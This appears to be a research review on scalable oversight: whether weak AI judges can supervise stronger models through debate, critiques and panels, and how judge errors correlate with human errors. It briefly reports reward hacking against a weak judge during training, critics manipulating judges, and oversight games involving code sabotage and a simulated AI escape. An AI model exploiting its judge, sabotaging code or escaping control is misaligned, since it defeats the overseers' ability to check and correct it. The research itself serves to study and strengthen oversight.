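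A judge that answers alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat. On text tasks where the judge had all the information, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone than after a debate. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters.

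Debate looked more promising when the stronger model could choose its side. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, although they also accepted somewhat fewer right ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict did not help and often hurt, unlike in Jayarao and colleagues' tests of small judges. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

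Some evidence suggests that people benefit from debate where weak models do not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. No source text was withheld from the judges. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it was about 50% after consultancy.

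Among the commercial models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and four others showed no significant change. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The comparison with people is imperfect because most of the models already knew most of the answers and had less to gain. Results were still mixed when Carro and colleagues told models to start from false beliefs. An experiment with only weak models as judges could easily have missed the benefit to people, though 57.6% is still not much better than guessing.

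### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues' experiments are the most detailed test of criticism when the judge can see both the problem and the answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model wrote the answers, a second copy of it acted as the critic, and the weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The critic could agree with the answer and both sides could win, so it had no reason to attack a correct one. The consultancy baseline was open, which makes it fairer than the one in the earlier experiments.

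They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. It starts with a separate F1 score for each kind of answer:

F1 = 2 × answers of that kind identified / (2 × answers of that kind identified + all mistaken verdicts)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two. The published error rates for Opus 4.6 and its judge, Opus 4.5, show how this works. Opus 4.6 solved 72 of 119 puzzles. After consultancy, the judge accepted 69 of the 72 correct answers but also 33 of the 47 wrong ones, for a total of 36 mistakes:

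- F1 for correct answers: 2 × 69 / (2 × 69 + 36) = 0.79
- F1 for wrong answers: 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 36) = 0.44

The macro-F1 is about 0.62. After a debate, the judge accepted 71 of the correct answers and 22 of the wrong ones. The F1 scores for the two classes are then 0.86 and 0.68, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.77.

| Stronger model / judge | Answer only | One critique | Consultancy | Full debate | Gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points (95% interval) |
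|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 17.0 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 8.7 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 8.3 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 16.0 | 19.2 | 27.7 | 18.5 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 14.9 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

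The four middle columns show the wrong answers that the judge accepted, as a percentage of all answers. On the three pairs where debate helped, this share was 7.3 to 10 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy. The share of correct answers that the judge rejected changed by less than 3 points.

Some of that improvement is due to consultancy being harmful. On the puzzles, hearing the generator defend its answer made both judges accept more wrong answers than they did from the answer alone. Opus 4.5 accepted slightly fewer wrong answers with no help than after a debate, but with no help it also rejected 25 of the 72 correct answers, most of which it presumably couldn't have found itself. After a debate it rejected one. Compared with seeing only the answer, debate helped this judge mainly by stopping it from rejecting correct answers.

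The gain for the larger Qwen pair also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own check, which led some judges to invent bugs. One claimed that a correct program would overwrite the last item of a list, although the line just above prevented this. A simpler prompt raised the judge's score after consultancy and left its score after debate almost unchanged, which cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues therefore report a range of gains from 7 to 16 points.

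Replacing the judge with a copy of the stronger Qwen model reduced the gain to 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 points with the simpler one, and the 1.9-point gain could be chance. The stronger judge could find most of the errors alone. Someone who can afford a better judge may therefore have little use for a critic, but someone supervising the most capable model available has no better judge to use.

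#### Rebuttals

Speeches after the first critique added no measurable benefit. On the three pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of the problems. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. A second consultant did not help either, so the critique's benefit did not come just from giving the judge more text. For grading finished answers, one critique seems to be better value than a full debate, at roughly a quarter of the price for the Gemini pair and half for the Opus pair.

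Debate may also help in training, where the generator can learn to exploit its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the judge graded answers without a critic, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With debate, the judge remained reliable throughout training and the model reached higher peak accuracy. But the critic can also learn to manipulate the judge unless the training constrains it.

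### Why criticism helped some judges and not others

In all five pairs, models were better at checking answers than at finding them. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked answers. This may help explain the judges' gains, but it cannot be enough on its own, since two of the five judges gained nothing.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. One is that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, or it has nothing useful to tell the judge. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that the critic's own ability limits how much it can help. The Opus critic missed 24 of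 the 47 wrong answers, and the judge still accepted 22 after the debate.

The judge must also check the criticism instead of repeating it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) illustrates this with a programming problem called "Construct a tree". The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The generator's program rejected values of s below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the answer, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it and tried n = 3 and s = 3. That case is impossible because the smallest total for three nodes is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

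To do this, the judge only had to check one claim about a small case, which is much easier than solving the problem.

In one problem from the gpt-oss pair, the program printed 4 for n = 0 when the right answer was 1. The critic identified this case but misreported the output. The judge then wrote out a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for n = 0, though no such rule existed, and declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

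To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Judge | Answer only | One critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 100 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67 | 16 | 82 | 31 |
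| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 25 | 67 | 53 |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less once a critic was present. They seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of doing their own checking. The exact percentages are uncertain because no person checked the reviewer's classifications, but a fall from 82% to 16% is too large for sampling error to explain.

A judge that cannot decide who is right in an argument may do better if the models settle their disagreement first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two stronger models work through their differences step by step, and the judge then sees the result. With one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for two stronger judges. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the critic is weaker than the model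 it criticises, and its criticism goes to that model rather than to a judge.

### Frame inheritance

A judge can do a lot of checking and still miss an error because of what Elasky and colleagues call frame inheritance. The judge adopts the generator's account of what the problem requires and confirms that the answer fits it, but never compares that account with the problem.

ARC-AGI-2 is especially prone to this. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, Opus 4.6 claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, some of them flipped. After consultancy, Opus 4.5 checked the answer against this pattern row by row, found that it matched and accepted the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. Testing the pattern on one of the example pairs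 would have shown that the claim was false.

In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the answer contained the input more than once, but later dropped the point. The judge went back to the objection and checked it against all five examples. Each example's output contained the input only once, so the judge rejected the answer. A critic can be useful even if it argues badly, because it gives the judge something to test that did not come from the generator.

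Frame inheritance appeared in 89% to 100% of the wrong puzzle answers that judges accepted. On programming problems, judges more often took shortcuts, such as repeating a claim from the transcript as though they had verified it. In 35% to 70% of the wrong programs they accepted, judges ran only the test cases that the generator or critic had supplied, which is closer to frame inheritance.

Critics also inherit the generator's frame. The reviewer found this in 85% to 100% of the cases where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, which is hardly surprising, since the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to compare the generator's account of the problem with the critic's before giving a verdict, but this comparison will not reveal a mistake that both accounts share.

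Critics also invent errors. They objected to correct answers in less than 2% of cases on the puzzles, but in 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems. One critic traced a correct program while leaving out a line that updated a counter, concluded that the program failed, and repeated the same faulty trace after the generator pointed out the omission. A false trace can mislead a judge that cannot run the code, whereas a false claim about a puzzle's rule is easy to test against the examples.

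### A check to run beforehand

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before using debate on a new kind of task. The check requires a small labeled sample of the stronger model's answers, like the one needed to measure the judge's error rates.

1. Have the judge grade each answer without help, and have the critic say whether it agrees with each answer.
2. Compare the two sets of verdicts with the labels. If the critic's macro-F1 is not clearly higher than the judge's, the critic has little to offer.
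3. Show the judge the critiques and let it grade the same answers again.
4. Read some of its reasoning. A judge that is really checking will work through the critic's counterexample or try a case of its own. A judge that only summarises who said what is unlikely to benefit.

The third step also directly measures whether the critique improves the verdicts. If the critique doesn't help, the two conditions help explain why. A poor critic needs replacing, while a judge that merely repeats the criticism may need a different prompt or a stronger model. More rounds of debate will probably not fix either problem.

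A very small sample is not enough to settle the question. With about 120 puzzles, the intervals for the two gains on ARC-AGI-2 ran from about 6 points to more than 20. The labels also have to be right. In earlier experiments on a set of Python problems called BigCodeBench, debate appeared to raise the share of wrong answers that judges accepted from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to flaws in the problems. One called for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included, which for January 1 to 10 means ten days, but the test required nine, so a judge that accepted the sensible program was marked wrong. They found flaws in 646 of the 1,140 problems.

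They left out mathematics for a related reason. In pilot debates, models often reached the right final answer through bad reasoning. In those cases, a critic that found a real flaw in the reasoning would have been wrong about the answer.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues identified the conditions from the same five pairs that the conditions are meant to explain. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so we can't tell whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a careful judge would gain from a mediocre critic. The type of task may also matter, since both puzzle pairs benefited but only one of the three programming pairs did. In their online summary, Elasky and colleagues attribute the split partly to the judge needing a minimum level of capability, which fits the same five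 results. They would most like to use the method on work without a checkable answer, such as research proposals, but they have not tested it there.

### When the capability gap grows

In each of the five pairs, the judge came from the same family as the model it judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens when the gap is wider. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

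overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the stronger model's rating minus the overseer's. The overseer succeeds half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when D is 400.

Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They then had the models play four games and rated each model separately as the overseer and as the overseer's opponent. The overseer had to judge a debate, find the liar in the party game Mafia, detect sabotage in a program or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story. A 400-point gap in general ratings can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, so they fitted a trend for each game.

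| Game | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume that the overseer uses a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, wherever that improves its chances. Success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. Debate has by far the highest rate, at 51.7%, but this is barely better than guessing, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. At larger gaps, the estimate for debate settles at about 50%.

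## Testing whether judges err where people err

Two evaluators who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of answers even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If a judge and a group of people agree 82% of the time, this may only mean that both are usually right.

Whether a weak model errs where people err matters when the model stands in for them. If people tend to miss gaps in an argument and the model tends to miss arithmetic slips, a researcher who relies on the model will overlook the gaps and worry about slips that people would have caught.

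### Comparing the overlap with chance

To test whether a judge errs where people err, researchers have both grade the same answers, whose correctness is already known, and count how many answers both misgrade. Suppose the judge misgrades 20 of every 100 answers and people misgrade 30. If their errors were unrelated, both would misgrade the same answer about 6 times in 100 (20% × 30%). A count of 15 would suggest that they tend to err on the same answers.

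| Illustrative figures, per 100 answers | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Judge wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The correlation between the two sets of errors, usually written as phi, is

phi = (share both wrong − product of the two error rates) / √(judge's error rate × judge's accuracy × people's error rate × people's accuracy)

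Here phi is (0.15 − 0.06) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70), or about 0.49. A phi of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means the judge and people err on exactly the same items. Phi can't reach 1 here because people make more errors than the judge. Even if people missed everything the judge missed, it would be only 0.76.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a similar measure, error consistency, to compare people with image classifiers. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, to whether each evaluator was right:

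kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, the judge and people are both right or both wrong on 80% of the answers. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 62%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47.

People miss 15 of the 20 errors the judge misses, so an error that gets past the judge will probably get past people too. But people miss 30 errors in all, so a researcher who used the judge to find those errors would find only half of them.

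Some of the overlap may also arise because the judge and people are both lenient. Suppose half of the 100 answers are wrong, and neither the judge nor people ever reject a correct one. The judge then accepts 20 of the 50 wrong answers, and people accept 30. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same 12 wrong answers on average, which is not far below the observed 15, and phi among the wrong answers is only 0.25. Researchers should therefore calculate the overlap separately for right and wrong answers, just as they separate the true positive and true negative rates.

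People also differ from one another, so a judge can't be expected to match them perfectly. In a test of visual grouping with ten people, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found an average kappa of 0.489 between pairs of people, with pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. On that task, a model with a kappa of 0.47 would resemble a person about as much as another person does. The figure will differ for other tasks, so a study needs several people to grade each answer. It also needs many answers, because with 100, the 95% interval around a phi of 0.49 runs from about 0.3 to 0.7.

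### What happens when people and models judge the same items

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reported the largest test of this kind in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with reliable answers. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception by a model and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

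In a study by Shi and colleagues, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22.0% of the items, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors were independent. Errors were more strongly correlated between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60) than between people and a model (0.41). The researchers chose the tasks because models did poorly on them, so these figures may not apply to easier tasks.

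The contrast was sharper in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), in which people and four models tried to detect synthetic images of legal evidence. Across 999 images, each model's correlation with people ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, while correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

Sometimes the errors of models and people overlap almost no more than chance would predict. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of small fine-tuned models with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. The models judged 56 pitches correctly, and the experts judged 37 correctly. Both were wrong on 20 pitches, or 22.5%, when chance would predict 21.7%, so the correlation between their errors (phi) was only about 0.03. These models might be useful graders, since they did better than the experts, but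 they couldn't be used to predict the experts' mistakes.

#### When matching people's accuracy looks like matching their errors

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested small models as replacements for people in a study of whether explanations help readers catch errors. They had 19 undergraduates and three small models judge 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, each with and without its explanation. They concluded that the models approximate people when the two are about equally capable.

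Their kappa measures agreement on the verdicts, "correct" or "incorrect", rather than on the errors. Two accurate evaluators will agree on most verdicts because both are usually right. The last two columns below give estimates of how much of the agreement this explains, assuming that people accepted about half of the answers. That assumption is reasonable because half were correct.

| Condition | Models' accuracy (%) | People's accuracy (%) | Kappa between verdicts | Approximate agreement (%) | Agreement if errors were unrelated (%) |
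|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, model gives a verdict immediately | 55.0 | 83.6 | 0.065 | 53 | 53 |
| Answer only, model reasons first | 85.0 | 83.6 | 0.481 | 74 | 74 |
| With explanation, model gives a verdict immediately | 84.8 | 80.9 | 0.501 | 75 | 72 |
| With explanation, model reasons first | 90.8 | 80.9 | 0.488 | 74 | 75 |

On these estimates, accuracy alone accounts for nearly all of the agreement. The rise in kappa from 0.065 to 0.481 means the models became about as accurate as the students, but there is little sign that they made the same mistakes. However, forty answers are too few to rule out a moderate overlap in their mistakes.

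The explanations raised the accuracy of models that gave an immediate verdict from 55.0% to 84.8%, while people's accuracy fell slightly. Part of the models' gain comes from Zhu and colleagues' choice of answers, half of which a model had misjudged without an explanation. But people and models also responded differently to consultancy in Khan and colleagues' experiment and to debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

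#### People who have help from a model

The overlap can also grow because people start to make the model's mistakes. On items that Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues' human raters were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they could see three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. Their overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the items that Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference.

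If the people who supplied the human labels used a model similar to the judge, comparing the judge with those labels will make it look more human than it is and hide some of its errors.

### When human ratings are the only standard

Many answers have no known right score, so researchers compare a judge's scores with people's. This measures how closely the judge matches human opinion, but not whether both are wrong. The level of agreement also depends on which metric the researchers use.

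A judge can be consistent without agreeing with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. On average, LLaMA's scores were 23 points higher than the human scores, and Qwen's were 9.5 points higher.

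The two models correlated more closely with each other, at 0.531, than either did with people. Agreement also varied a lot by subject. LLaMA's correlation with people was 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote the answers, so the judges were much stronger than the model they graded. The results are a reason for caution about the judges' consistency, but they don't measure how weak judges perform on strong models.

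#### Judges that agree with people as well as people agree with one another

For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 68,067 answers to riddles from dozens of cultures. Two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded many of the same answers. On answers that two people had labelled, agreement (kappa) was 0.80 between the two people and 0.79 to 0.81 between people and either model. By this measure, the models are interchangeable with native speakers as judges.

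The judges' errors were concentrated on particular kinds of answers. Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people considered valid but different from the reference answer, compared with about 5% of those that people simply marked correct. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second judge often did not help. They were also lenient towards the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. Someone using the judges to supervise a strong model would therefore get worse results than they would expect from the overall kappa.

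Disagreement between the judges helped identify answers that people found difficult. Where the judges disagreed on whether an answer was correct, people disagreed with each other 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as where the judges agreed. A researcher could use the judges' disagreement to decide which answers need a second human opinion, but it would not reveal errors that both judges make.

#### Scores that are too sharp

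In *EuroExec* (2026), Arnal, Denfir and colleagues had 47 business experts write 413 tasks based on cases from their own work. Two experts independently graded each answer from six leading models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the same answers. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two graders rank the answers, was 0.47 to 0.51 between DeepSeek and an individual expert, but only 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts.

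The judge exaggerated the differences between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave the best model, Claude Fable 5, an average of 4.14 and the worst, Mistral Large, 3.04, a gap of 1.10 points. The judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.82. Arnal and colleagues believe that this exaggeration artificially raises the judge's correlation with people.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching doesn't change. Another possibility is that the experts' rankings varied a lot and the judge's varied less. A judge that put the stronger models first on nearly every task could match each expert better than the experts matched one another, even if it didn't judge like any of them. The average of many experts' rankings would probably also match each expert better than the experts matched one another.

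How much the judge's disagreement with the experts matters depends on how the scores are used. Both put the six models in the same order, so either set of scores would work for a leaderboard. But Arnal and colleagues required a score of at least 3, among other things, to count a task as solved, and Mistral Large's average is just above 3 according to the experts and well below 3 according to the judge.

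### Shared biases and biases that only models have

People and models may both prefer longer answers, but there is little direct evidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that models tend to favour long texts and options in certain positions, and that human annotators sometimes have similar biases.

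Tiwari measured how answer length correlated with the scores people and models gave to the same answers. The correlation was 0.159 for people, 0.091 for LLaMA and −0.108 for Qwen. Only the figure for people is clearly different from zero, so this is not good evidence that the models shared people's preference for longer answers. That preference may not be a bias, since longer answers may be better. Half of the answers were no longer than 77 characters, so the results may be very different for a strong model's long, polished answers.

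#### Harsher scores

Models often grade more harshly than people do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models and two "decision models" with human labels on 5,003 judgments of whether, or how well, a text met one criterion. Decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict but write no text. On essays by English learners, people gave one of the top two scores 36.3% of the time. The three language models and Jev, one of the decision models, each did so at most 4.2% of the time. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), strong models also scored debating speeches lower than people did, although some of the model judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

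Different instructions may partly explain this. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Giving untrained people the same criteria could test this. If they also scored too low, the models would be good stand-ins for untrained readers even though they disagree with trained raters. The second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the raters' essay scores about as accurately as the raters matched one another's, so models don't inevitably score too low.

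A uniform difference in severity is fairly easy to correct with some human labels, but mistakes on particular items are harder. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors on graded scales about which Jev was most confident. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict on those items 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% based on how often each gave that verdict on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

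Some of Jev's confident errors may not really be errors. Jev made 72 of them on items with several human raters, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62. In those cases, the models may have shared a minority human opinion. The other ten are better evidence that models make mistakes people do not.

#### Favouring similar models

A model can prefer its own style of writing. People have no reason to share that preference, but they may have a similar one. Goel and colleagues mention research in which human recruiters favoured candidates with skills like their own. If models and people both prefer answers that resemble what they would have written, the same tendency will lead them to make different errors.

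Goel and colleagues tested whether model judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges graded 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the right answers. The researchers measured similarity by how often two models chose the same option on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Unlike error consistency, this measure distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

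Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was generally stronger for small judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged that the small Qwen2.5-7B was right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

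A judge can favor a model's answers without preferring their style, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model will see nothing wrong with the answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of this in *Verification Mirage*, which tested six small models on questions about medical images. Each model graded wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how easy each error was to accept. When the models solved the problems again without seeing the wrong answer, they made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time.

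Neither experiment included a human comparison. Nguyen and colleagues' study provides some indirect evidence, because its native speakers rejected answers from strong models that both judges accepted. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other did not, so favouritism within the family can't fully explain why both accepted those answers. Strong models' wrong answers may also seem more plausible to any model.

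### Errors that different models share

A common way to avoid this favouritism is to choose a judge from another company, but this helps less than one might expect because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, answered by 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

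Random choice is a baseline that's easy to exceed. Exam writers try to include tempting wrong options, and students who get a question wrong probably don't choose at random either. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. But this wouldn't explain why certain models agree more than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models, using their own measure.

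Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overestimated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked them wrong when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong. A weak judge that grades by comparing answers with its own will therefore tend to underrate a strong model. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* were instead lenient towards the strongest models, but they had reference answers and didn't have to rely on their own.

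If these trends continue, a more capable judge will catch more errors overall, but it will increasingly miss the same errors as other capable models, and its mistakes will not necessarily become more like people's.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often take a majority vote among several judges. If the judges made errors independently and each was right more than half the time, adding more of them would move the panel's accuracy toward 100%. Shared errors limit how much adding judges can improve accuracy.

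The number of effective votes expresses this limit. Suppose a panel has k judges, each judge's errors have variance v, and every pair of judges has the same error correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

variance of the sum = kv + k(k − 1)rv

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

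The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes.

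| Judges on the panel | Effective votes at a correlation of 0.20 | At 0.391 | At 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.55 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.67 |

The effective number of votes can't exceed 1/r, however many judges join the panel. At Kohli's correlation, five judges provide about 90% as many effective votes as nine.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% as a panel. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

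Some items are harder for everyone, which could by itself make the models' errors correlate. To check this, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so this kind of difficulty explains only a small part of it. The models also had a bias toward contradiction that most people lacked. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and about half of their mistakes on these items were labeling an item a contradiction when most people did not.

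Kohli used ten human labels per item to estimate that a panel of people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The comparison favors people because their own majority defined the right answer, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

#### Making a panel more independent

Asking the same judge several times helps little if it nearly always gives the same score, as Tiwari's judges did. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the options left Kohli's number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason first reduced it to 1.94. Prompting doesn't easily make models err differently from people either. In a forecasting experiment, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were positively correlated and that only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

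Using models from different companies also made little difference. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.389 for models from different families and only 0.047 higher for models from the same family. The closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.603. Measuring the correlations on labelled answers is better than guessing them from the models' names. Kohli's estimates became stable after about 200 items.

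Weak judges may have an advantage here, since less accurate models share fewer errors. But each vote is also less accurate, and the majority can be wrong more often than a single judge. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that judges can do worse than chance on hard problems, which are the ones where people would most want a second opinion.

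#### When a panel still helps

A panel is useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli's panel was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than its average member. Someone with enough labelled answers to identify the best judge can simply use that judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found no panel that was significantly better than its most accurate member.

Panels can also help show which answers people should check. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and when at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A company could send the disputed answers to people and accept the unanimous verdicts if it can tolerate an error rate of about 9% on those. It should still have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because otherwise it would never find the errors that all the judges share.

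Adding people to a panel should help more than adding another model. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, so by the same formula the two together are worth 1.25 independent votes. The correlation between a model and a group of people was 0.41, which makes that pair worth 1.42. If someone could always tell who was right when Sonnet and the people disagreed, accuracy on the study's items would rise from 65.3% to 78.0%.

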